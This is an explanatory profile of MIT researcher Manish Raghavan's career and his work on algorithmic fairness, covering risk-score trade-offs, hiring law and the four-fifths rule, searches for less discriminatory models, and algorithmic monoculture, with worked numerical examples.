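# The Career and Research of Manish Raghavan

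## Education, appointments and honors

Manish Raghavan is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies the effects of algorithmic decision-making, the use of computed predictions or rankings to make or shape decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to, or release on bail. Often the prediction is a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as reoffending or repaying a loan. When someone applies for a car loan, for example, the lender's software typically uses the applicant's debts and payment history to estimate the chance of repayment, and the lender bases the decision largely on that number.

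In *Manish Raghavan*, a short profile from a postdoctoral year at Harvard, Raghavan listed hiring, lending and criminal justice among the settings he had studied, and economics, sociology and law as the fields he drew on. In *Algorithms and AI for a better world*, a profile from MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, he says that past hiring practices were hardly worth preserving, and that tools that learn from records of those practices repeat their mistakes. But discrimination by people has always been hard to measure, and software is sometimes easier to observe than a manager. One goal of his work is to use that visibility to detect when a system is behaving badly.

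### Berkeley, Cornell and industry

Raghavan had wanted to be a doctor but turned to computing just before college. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, which his 2022 CV dates to 2012–2016. In April 2014, as a second-year student, he published a conference paper with three co-authors on finding duplicate entries in a database of places. He later shared a patent on a related problem with two of them. He also taught for four semesters, running sections of 30 to 50 students in data structures, discrete mathematics and the theory of computing. Berkeley named him an Outstanding Graduate Student Instructor for 2015–2016, although he was still an undergraduate.

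He spent the summer of 2015 at Cornell University doing research with Jon Kleinberg, a professor of computer science and information science there. They worked on a mathematical model of people who give too much weight to the present and know that they do, and published it the next year with Sigal Oren. He told MIT EECS that he decided to do a PhD at Cornell because of that summer, and he began it in 2016 with Kleinberg as his advisor.

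Raghavan's first well-known paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, was on the program of a workshop in New York by November 18 of that year, during his first semester. He wrote it with Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. The paper proves that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. The *Washington Post* and ProPublica covered it.

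He spent his summers in industry. At Microsoft Research in New York in 2017, he worked on fairness in contextual bandits, algorithms that pick an option for each person who arrives, record the result of only that option, and adjust. People given an experimental option may do worse so that those who come later can benefit. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), which resulted from this work, examines who bears that harm and when the people arriving are varied enough for the system to learn without deliberately experimenting on any of them.

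The next summer, at Google in Mountain View, he analyzed user behavior on social media and worked on stochastic probing, the problem of choosing what to try next when any attempt may fail. For example, an employer with a few posts to fill by a deadline must decide which candidates to ask first, knowing that any of them may decline. He published this work in 2019 as *Hiring Under Uncertainty*, with Manish Purohit and Sreenivas Gollapudi.

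Raghavan's stay at Facebook was the longest of the three. He started in New York as a research intern in May 2019 and stayed on as a visiting researcher from that September until August 2021, during the last two years of his PhD. He evaluated the social impacts of the company's products and prepared teaching materials on algorithmic fairness. On the *Other Writing* page of his website, he also lists a 2021 technical report, with 15 co-authors, on applying fairness methods to systems already in production. He had therefore worked inside a large platform before he published his theory of how platforms misread their users, and in May 2022 he presented that theory to Facebook's data scientists.

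### The dissertation

Raghavan finished at Cornell in 2021 with a thesis called "The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making". In an October interview, he told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2022) that he had wanted to "rigorously work through the consequences" of deploying algorithms, especially predictive ones. Because the subject is so broad, the thesis draws ideas and techniques from computer science, economics and legal scholarship. It is organized loosely by field, though he said the three are not always cleanly separated.

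His papers from the Cornell years draw on both computer science and economics. The proof about fair risk scores is theoretical computer science, while *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), with Kleinberg, is closer to economics. People who know how an evaluator will judge them put their effort where the rule rewards it, and a student facing a badly designed exam may find it easier to cheat than to learn. The evaluator therefore has to find a rule that rewards worthwhile effort.

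Raghavan addresses legal questions in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), which he wrote with Solon Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Computer scientists have proposed a similar approach, counterfactual explanations, which tell applicants what change would have led to approval. Both kinds of explanation rest on easily overlooked assumptions, including that a change in a figure on file corresponds to something the applicant can do.

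The thesis won ACM's Doctoral Dissertation Award for 2021, which Harvard CRCS reported on June 2, 2022, in *CRCS Postdoc Manish Raghavan awarded 2021 ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2022). Cornell's computer science department also gave the thesis its own dissertation prize, and SIGecom, ACM's group for economics and computation, gave it an honorable mention. ACM then published it as a book, Raghavan's *The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), number 53 in the ACM Books series.

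### Harvard and MIT

Raghavan spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, starting in August 2021. He worked there with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, according to his MIT Sloan faculty page, *Manish Raghavan*. (Harvard closed the center at the end of the 2024–2025 academic year, after two decades.) During the fellowship he already had his next job, at MIT. He started there in August 2022 according to his CV, or in September according to the MIT School of Engineering's announcement of his arrival, *Manish Raghavan*.

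Raghavan holds a shared position at MIT in the Sloan School of Management and EECS, linked through the Schwarzman College of Computing. The college created a number of these positions to encourage work between computer science and other fields. Moore and Halpern (2026), in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, describe colleagues who hold the same kind of position between EECS and mathematics, or EECS and political science.

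When an ACM interviewer asked Raghavan about being a theorist of algorithms in a management school, he said the job was a chance to broaden the scope of his work and make it more appealing to business audiences. He also said he planned new classes for both computer science and MBA students. He has since taught courses on AI and society, AI for business, and the ethics of computing.

As of December 2026, he is an assistant professor of information technology at MIT Sloan. He also holds the Drew Houston (2005) Career Development chair, so Sloan lists him as a "Career Development Professor" as well. This title comes with the chair and does not mean he is a full professor.

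He is also a principal investigator at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, where some of his work has brought him back to medicine. One project concerns the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which hospitals use to triage patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. He told MIT EECS that the score does about as well as physicians on average, but that it may be wrong for some individual patients or small groups for whom the doctor is likely to be right. The project aims to identify those patients in advance so that doctors' judgment can be used where it helps most.

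### Collaborators

Raghavan rarely writes alone, and Kleinberg is by far the most frequent co-author, sharing 12 of the 20 publications on Raghavan's 2022 CV. Their joint work covers fairness, hiring, strategic behavior and the psychology of planning. The two wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), on the harm of many firms relying on one algorithm, without other co-authors.

Raghavan's website lists four papers with Mullainathan, a behavioral economist, all co-authored with Kleinberg. The first is the proof about risk scores. The other three, from 2022 and 2023, deal with what an algorithm can and cannot infer about people from their behavior. Mullainathan has since moved to MIT, where he has appointments in economics and EECS, so he and Raghavan are now colleagues.

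Raghavan's work with Barocas and Karen Levy is closer to law and company practice. Barocas studies the ethics and policy of machine learning, and Levy is a sociologist with legal training. The three worked with Kleinberg on the 2020 study of what vendors of hiring software claim about bias. All four also contributed to *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), which considers how computing research can help with social problems whose roots are not technical. It suggests, among other things, that computing can serve as a diagnostic by measuring problems it cannot solve. Barocas and Raghavan have continued to work together, partly on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can predict an outcome about equally well while treating individuals differently. A lender or employer with such a choice can look for a model with a smaller gap between groups.

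Dwork is best known for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published statistics reveal very little about any one person. Several of her papers with Raghavan concern the US census. In one, they test swapping, an older privacy method in which the Census Bureau exchanges some households' records between areas before publishing its tables. In another, they give a method for generating synthetic census data. They have also modeled, with Kleinberg and Chris Hays, how content moderation rules affect which online communities form, and how networks of personal contacts produce inequality in hiring.

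### Other honors

As a graduate student, Raghavan held a Cornell fellowship (2016–2017), a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship (2017–2021) and a Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship (2018–2020). Two of his papers have since won prizes. One, written with Kleinberg and Mullainathan, won the Exemplary Applied Modeling Track Paper award at the 2022 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. It models users whose immediate wants conflict with their longer-term ones.

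Hays, Raghavan and three others won the Best Paper Award at The Web Conference in 2023 for a study of software that detects automated accounts on Twitter. They found that very simple rules scored almost as well as elaborate detectors on most of the standard datasets. This mainly reflects a weakness in the datasets, whose makers had collected and labeled accounts in such simple ways that a high score doesn't show much about how a detector would perform elsewhere.

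Raghavan's latest honor is an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, which MIT Sloan dates to October 14, 2026. AI2050, a program of Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, asks fellows to imagine that AI has turned out hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work on the problems people must have solved to get there. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the previous year's early-career awards went to postdoctoral and pre-tenure researchers, each for a three-year project. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts 28 fellows in the 2026 cohort, 22 early-career and six senior. Mullainathan is one of the senior fellows, and Moore and Halpern describe his project as turning patterns that AI can detect into theories that people can test.

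## Conflicting definitions of fairness and the case of hiring software

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that gave judges risk scores from 1 to 10 for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Black defendants had received higher scores than white defendants, both among people who were arrested again and among those who were not. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

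Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate, so a judge could read a score the same way for both. As Raghavan later wrote in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024), the two sides agreed on the data but disagreed about which comparison reveals bias.

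### Three conditions that conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, restated the two positions as three conditions on a risk score:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the people in each group who get a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
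- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Northpointe's defense rested on calibration, while ProPublica had found that COMPAS failed the two balance conditions.

To see why the conditions conflict, suppose that a score meets all three. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate, p. This gives one equation for each group:

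(1 − p)x + py = p

If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the equations simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. The score must therefore predict perfectly, giving 0% to everyone without the outcome and 100% to everyone with it.

Real tools fall far short of this. Northpointe's own analysis implies that if you picked one defendant who was rearrested and one who was not, COMPAS would rank the first as riskier only about 70% of the time.

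An imperfect score has to break at least one condition. In a simple example, two groups have 100 people each, and a calibrated tool gives everyone a score of either 60% or 10%. In the group with a base rate of 50%, 80 people get the higher score and 48 of them are rearrested, as are 2 of the other 20. In the group with a base rate of 20%, only 20 people get the higher score and 12 of them are rearrested, as are 8 of the other 80. Each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups, but people who are never rearrested have an average score of 42% in the first group and 15% in the second. ProPublica found this kind of gap, which arises here even though the tool is calibrated.

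The three conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make the two equations identical and leave x and y free to vary. Many scores will still fail a balance condition, but the tool can always meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate, although that score doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

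The proof uses only averages, so it applies to any method of estimating risk. Replacing COMPAS with a judge's intuition would therefore not avoid the conflict. Around the same time, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for tools that give a yes-or-no prediction.

### Does fairness require all three?

The theorem creates a dilemma only if fairness requires all three conditions. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, of the three, fairness requires at most calibration. He imagines people who each hold a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and who are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict who will get heads. The best possible rule uses the chance on each person's coin as their score. Since the score doesn't depend on the room, it is hard to see how the rule could be unfair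 to anyone because of their room.

In Room A, 12 people hold coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 hold coins with a 12.5% chance. In Room B, 10 people hold coins with a 60% chance and 10 hold coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The scores are calibrated in both rooms. But people who get heads have an average score of about 69% in Room A and 52% in Room B. People who get tails average about 31% in Room A and 48% in Room B. Both balance conditions fail because the coins in Room A are easier to predict.

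Hedden accepts that race is not like a randomly assigned room, since race has been a basis of oppression and influences the facts that go into a prediction. But one fair rule that breaks a condition is enough to show that fairness does not require it. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. If so, a conclusion about coins may not apply to defendants.

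Hedden's example seems to show that unequal average scores are not unfair in themselves, but it is mainly about predictions, which Hedden distinguishes from the decisions people base on them. A court that jails people with high scores can still harm one group more than another through the tool's mistakes, even if the scores are calibrated.

In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan reports Hedden's argument alongside that of the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who holds that calibration is about what to believe, whereas fairness is about how to act. He finds no consensus and thinks the right measure depends on the setting.

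Raghavan sees fairness measures mainly as diagnostic tools that can reveal serious problems, and doubts that they can certify a system as fair. The theorem limits even this use, since any imperfect score will fail at least one test when base rates differ. Whoever uses the score therefore has to decide which failures matter and defend that choice. They can also change what the score is used for. If a court offers support to people with high scores instead of jailing them, the unequal errors remain but may be less objectionable. He adds that in some settings it may be better not to base the decision on a prediction at all.

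### Hiring and the four-fifths rule

US employment law starts from the share of each group that an employer selects, a simpler quantity than any in the theorem. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It also covers disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group without good reason.

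A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the worker shows a significant gap in selection rates between groups. The employer can then respond that the practice is a valid way to choose employees and that the business needs it. Even if this defense succeeds, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer about as well with a smaller gap.

The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. It comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. Suppose an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Dividing 35 by 50 gives a ratio of 0.7, which is below 0.8, so the rule flags the procedure. If the employer selected 40% of the women, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the rule would not flag the procedure.

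This is a crude test. An employer who hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails with a ratio of 0.6, though the gap could easily be chance. An employer who hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with 0.82, though that gap is almost certainly not chance. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, argue that the test often flags the wrong practices and misses ones that deserve scrutiny. They also stress that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize researchers in responsible AI for treating one part of the law as if it were the whole.

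### What the vendors disclosed

Companies that sell hiring software have relied on this rule. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, published at a conference in 2020, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) examined what such companies told the public. They started with 322 companies, mostly recruiting start-ups, and narrowed these down to 18 that used predictive technology to assess applicants before an interview. In April 2019 they followed every internal link on each company's website, read the reports and watched the webinars.

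Eleven of the vendors used questionnaires, six analyzed video interviews and six had applicants play games, with some offering more than one format. Eight built their tests from data on a client's past and current employees. But an employer has no record of how the people it rejected would have performed, and its measures of success, such as performance reviews, may be biased.

Of the 18 vendors, 15 mentioned bias at least in general terms, but only 7 discussed legal compliance or unequal selection rates for their own products. Three of those 7 named the four-fifths rule. Thirteen vendors gave no information about validation, the evidence that a test predicts something relevant to the job.

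The study shows only what vendors were disclosing in 2019, not how their tools worked, and a company may have done careful testing that it never published. Still, an outsider could not have learned from most of these websites whether the product worked.

Several vendors described a similar way of removing bias. They built a model, compared its selection rates across groups, changed the model if the gap was too large, and tested it again. HireVue and pymetrics, for example, removed or reduced the weight of information closely correlated with a protected trait. They said this could shrink the gap with little loss of accuracy.

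A more direct method would be to rank applicants only within their own group and take the top 10% of each. This equalizes selection rates and preserves the ranking within each group. The US Employment Service once reported scores on its aptitude test this way, but Congress banned the practice in 1991. Vendors therefore used data on race or sex while building a model but did not give the finished model those traits as inputs.

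### When a warning sign becomes a target

The four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines was meant as a check on decisions that an employer had already made. A software vendor can instead adjust a model to pass the test before anyone applies. Raghavan and Kim argue that using the rule this way raises new problems, including the risk that developers will game the test.

Equal selection rates do not show whether an employer is choosing well. A tool could pick the 40 most skilled of 100 men but choose 40 of 100 women by lottery. The ratio of selection rates would be 1.0, but a highly skilled woman would have no better chance than any other woman. Employment researchers say a test has differential validity when it ranks members of one group more accurately than members of another. Raghavan and colleagues found that the legal emphasis on selection rates gave vendors little reason to look for it.

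A model tuned to pass the test may never face a legally rigorous check of whether it works, because the federal guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if it has a disparate impact. The ratio also depends on the applicants being assessed, so a model that passes on data from recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan may fail among warehouse applicants in New York.

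Raghavan has taken these concerns to lawmakers and regulators. In 2020 he testified on Int. No. 1894, a New York City bill that became the city's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. On January 31, 2023, he and Kim were panelists at an EEOC hearing on AI and employment discrimination. Webber (2023), a lawyer who wrote about the hearing in *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule*, concluded that the agency should drop the rule.

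In their published proposals, Raghavan and Kim leave some role for tests of selection rates and recommend a combination of measures that uses the extra information available while a developer is building a model. The hiring study had already called for more disclosure by vendors and for tests of differential validity. It also asked the EEOC to clarify how the law applies to software that removes bias, and suggested rethinking what counts as legal proof of validity. A model can find a real correlation that nobody can explain, such as one between the rhythm of an applicant's voice and job performance, and that correlation may stand in for a disability or another protected trait.

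### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

Software also makes it easier to look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is one part of a discrimination case. An employer who wants to know whether a different set of managers would hire more fairly has to train them and wait for the results. A developer can train another model and compare the two on the same records in an afternoon. Raghavan and colleagues saw that this could change what the law requires. If a vendor can easily find an equally good model with a smaller gap between groups, an employer who does not use it may be liable for the avoidable disparity.

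Such models often exist because of model multiplicity, which Emily Black, Raghavan and Barocas examined in a 2022 paper. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, and there is rarely one model that fits the data best.

For example, suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and half of each group is qualified. One model wrongly accepts 20 unqualified men and wrongly rejects 20 qualified women, so it selects 70 men and 30 women. Another makes 10 mistakes of each kind in each group and selects 50 men and 50 women. Both are right about 160 of the 200 applicants.

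Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, asked how a court should recognize a better model. Comparing results on existing data is not enough, because someone who has the data can build a rule to fit it. For example, a plaintiff could propose accepting every good borrower in the lender's old records and everyone who applied later. This rule has perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap in acceptance rates between groups on the second, but no lender could use it. The paper therefore defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected, on new people, to be at least as accurate as the existing model and to have a significantly smaller gap.

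Hindsight makes this harder. Suppose two models look identical during development, the firm picks one, and data from later applicants show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues favor using only the data the firm had at the time to judge whether it acted wrongly, but the newer data are clearly useful for deciding which model it should use from now on. They leave courts to resolve the tension between these two aims.

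They also considered two excuses that a firm might give. One is that any reduction in the gap must reduce accuracy. This is true of a perfect model when base rates differ, but not of a model that is well short of perfect.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has two groups of 100 loan applicants, of whom 50% and 20% would repay. A model's usefulness score is the share of good borrowers it accepts minus the share of bad borrowers it accepts. A perfect model scores 1 and accepts 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second. Accepting 30 bad borrowers from the second group as well would close the gap in acceptance rates. Because there are 130 bad borrowers in all, this would lower the score by 30/130, to about 0.77. Any model that scores no higher than that therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. For example, a model that accepts 80% of good borrowers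 and 20% of bad ones scores 0.6, so it has such an alternative.

Laufer and colleagues have refuted the claim that no better rule could exist, but they have not shown that a firm can always find one. The alternative in the example relies on knowing in advance who will repay, which no lender knows.

The other excuse is that the search is too difficult. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But they proved that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. A close answer is enough if the law requires only that an alternative be meaningfully better. They also tried a simple search on a standard census dataset, retraining a model up to 100 times and keeping the version with the smallest gap. On average, the gap on new data shrank as they trained more models, with no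 loss of usefulness.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), by Hays, Laufer, Barocas and Raghavan, gives a rule for when a firm can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The developer first decides how large an expected improvement would justify the cost of training one more model. After each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from the next one, and stops when this limit falls below that threshold.

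If the best of 61 models has a gap of 5 percentage points, then at 95% confidence, the chance that the next model will beat it is at most about 11%. No model can reduce the gap by more than 5 points, so the expected improvement is at most about 0.56 points. With limited data, the model with the smallest measured gap probably leads partly because of luck, so the guarantee also requires that the effect of this luck not shrink as the search continues.

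The limit is conservative. In tests on lending, employment and mortgage data, the actual gain from training one more model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. A firm could show a court such a result as evidence of a reasonable search. However, the result covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, and different data or a different definition of a good employee might still produce a better model.

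Regulators, by contrast, may need to judge from limited data whether any better model exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), by other researchers, offers a statistical test of the hypothesis that none exists.

US law is unsettled on how much a company must search for less discriminatory alternatives to a model. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that a company defending a model with a disparate impact should have to show that it made a reasonable search before using the model. The federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs to adopt an alternative, but in 2023 it said that some added cost does not rule an alternative out. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau encouraged lenders to search.

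Federal support weakened in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves under Title VII, which has expressly allowed them since 1991 and which the order did not repeal. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Hays and colleagues still say that failing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative could lead to liability.

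## When many decision-makers use the same algorithm

Discrimination law applies to one employer's hiring procedure at a time. But many employers buy software from the same few vendors, so an applicant may face the same model repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies settings in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Lenders that assess credit in similar ways can likewise all fail at once when the economy changes. Another worry is that if a shared algorithm underrates a job applicant, every employer using it may reject them.

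Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that adopting the same algorithm can leave firms with worse hires on average, even when the algorithm is more accurate than their own recruiters and no shock occurs. This result goes further than the two earlier worries, which leave open the possibility that a more accurate algorithm improves the average decision in ordinary times.

### The hiring model

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order. The first hires its top-ranked candidate, and the second hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.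 Social welfare is the total value of the two hires.

The theorem has two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position:** when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. This means that the firm hiring second does better with a fresh ranking than with the runner-up on the first firm's list.
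- **Preference for weaker competition:** the firm hiring second gets a better candidate on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if they both kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

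For example, suppose that three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The correct ranking has a weight of 1. For each pair of candidates in the wrong order, multiply the weight by 0.5 if the ranking comes from a recruiter, or by 0.46 if it comes from the algorithm. A ranking's probability is its share of the total weight. (This is the Mallows model, a standard way to describe rankings with errors.) A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

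| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiter** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In each column the algorithm gives the higher value, so both firms adopt it and get 1.236 each. If they had used two recruiters instead, they would have got 1.241 each, and their total would have been 2.483 rather than 2.472.

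The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 1.429 to 1.472, but the second firm then has to take the runner-up on the same list. That candidate is worth 1 on average, compared with 1.054 when the recruiters are independent, because an independent second recruiter may spot a good candidate whom the first one ranked too low.

The effect in this example is small, about half a percent, and occurs only if the algorithm's multiplier lies between about 0.450 and 0.468. If the multiplier is higher, at least one firm does better by keeping its recruiter. If it is lower, the algorithm is so accurate that both firms gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, with bell-shaped errors, in which the loss is about 4%.

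The result also depends on the type of error in the rankings. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. For bell-shaped errors added to each candidate's value, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the conditions only for the case of three candidates. The Plackett–Luce model fills each place in a ranking by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates. In that model, choosing from a new ranking is no better than taking the runner-up from the old one, so firms should always use the most accurate ranking they can get.

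### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how much value can be lost to monoculture. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved that once no firm can gain by changing its ranking, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best total that any combination of rankings could achieve. This bound holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, and in some cases the loss comes arbitrarily close to half.

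The proof compares the firms' actual hires with the hires they would make under the best combination. If candidates who account for at least half the value of those best hires are taken by other firms before the firms that would have hired them get their turn, then the actual hires include that value. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when the firms choose, and each firm could pursue its share of that value by switching to the ranking it uses in the best combination. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

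Robert Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but the guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that no candidate has a negative value. The 2021 model allows for workers who cost a firm more than they produce, and Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan found cases in which monoculture turns a positive total into a negative one. The second is roughly that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A tool that consistently underrates one group could violate this assumption, and without it the loss has no limit.

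### Applicants whom every employer rejects

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied the harm to individuals. They extended the idea of monoculture to systems that share only parts, such as training data, and measured how often every system fails the same person. Suppose three systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would reject the same person 0.1% of the time. If they actually do so 1% of the time, the actual rate is 10 times the expected rate.

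In tests on three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Systems that kept the shared model fixed and trained only a simple final step failed the same people more often than systems that retrained the model.

Raghavan has since argued against much of this worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person misses out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Being rejected by one firm also doesn't lead to being rejected by all of them, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the next.

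Hedden and Raghavan find that sharing an algorithm can make it either more or less likely that a whole social group gets nothing. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one makes this outcome more likely. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, but a mix of algorithms still could.

Variety doesn't necessarily spread jobs around over time either. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B misses out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again.

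This reply is strongest for final hiring decisions, where each person can take only one job. Bommasani and colleagues' main example is résumé screening, where every firm can interview the same few people. Hedden and Raghavan answer that an interview is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people where one person can win everything, as with film awards.

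### The value of independent judgments

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that many separate judgments contain more information than one. They discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which firms use independent, equally accurate algorithms. As the number of firms grows, the chance that they hire only the best candidates approaches 100%, as long as extreme errors are rare enough.

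But real judgments are not independent. Recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and developers train algorithms on overlapping data. This also limits how widely the 2021 theorem applies, since it assumes that recruiters make independent mistakes.

Firms could also pool their judgments and all use the average. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, pooled rankings led to slightly better hires than separate ones, and both did better than a single ordinary algorithm. In practice, though, someone would have to collect every recruiter's opinion of every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of automating the work.

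To Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most compelling objection is that a shared system may stop learning. If the first few recruiters ignore a candidate's profile, a platform may stop showing it, and nobody finds out whether the low estimate was wrong. They proved a version of this for people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. Over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely than people in separate groups with separate records to end up wrong about which option is better.

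Separate assessments also did better than a single shared one in a simulated job market with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, though pooled assessments led to the best hires. The problem may be milder in practice, since large platforms show some results they expect to be worse to learn from them.

### Generative AI and pricing

Several studies have found that people who use generative AI produce more similar work. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), Raghavan argues that this similarity is unlikely to last in markets that reward novelty. In his model, each player uses an AI tool to produce one of many possible outputs, and an output is worth less to each player if others produce it too. Players can make a tool's outputs more or less varied, but they can't change how the tool ranks them.

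Suppose two players use the same tool, which can produce one output worth 3 and another worth 2, and players who choose the same output split its value. If both always choose the first output, they get 3 in total, and each would do better to choose the second one sometimes. They settle on choosing the first 80% of the time, for an average total of 3.6. The best they could do with a common strategy is to choose it 60% of the time, for an average total of 3.8. Raghavan proved that, in general, more competition leads to more variety, but less than would be best for everyone.

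He tested the theory on Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a given category that starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Six small language models played 25 rounds under a milder rule that split the points for duplicate answers. With a single player, Llama 3.1 was the best choice because it gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With many players, most did better with Phi-3.5, which gave a wider variety of valid answers. Choosing a model by a standard benchmark that scores one answer at a time would therefore lead to the wrong choice for a crowded market.

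The argument holds only when people are penalized for producing similar work. Teachers who use AI to write homework problems, for example, have little reason to avoid duplicates, so Raghavan expects their problems to stay similar.

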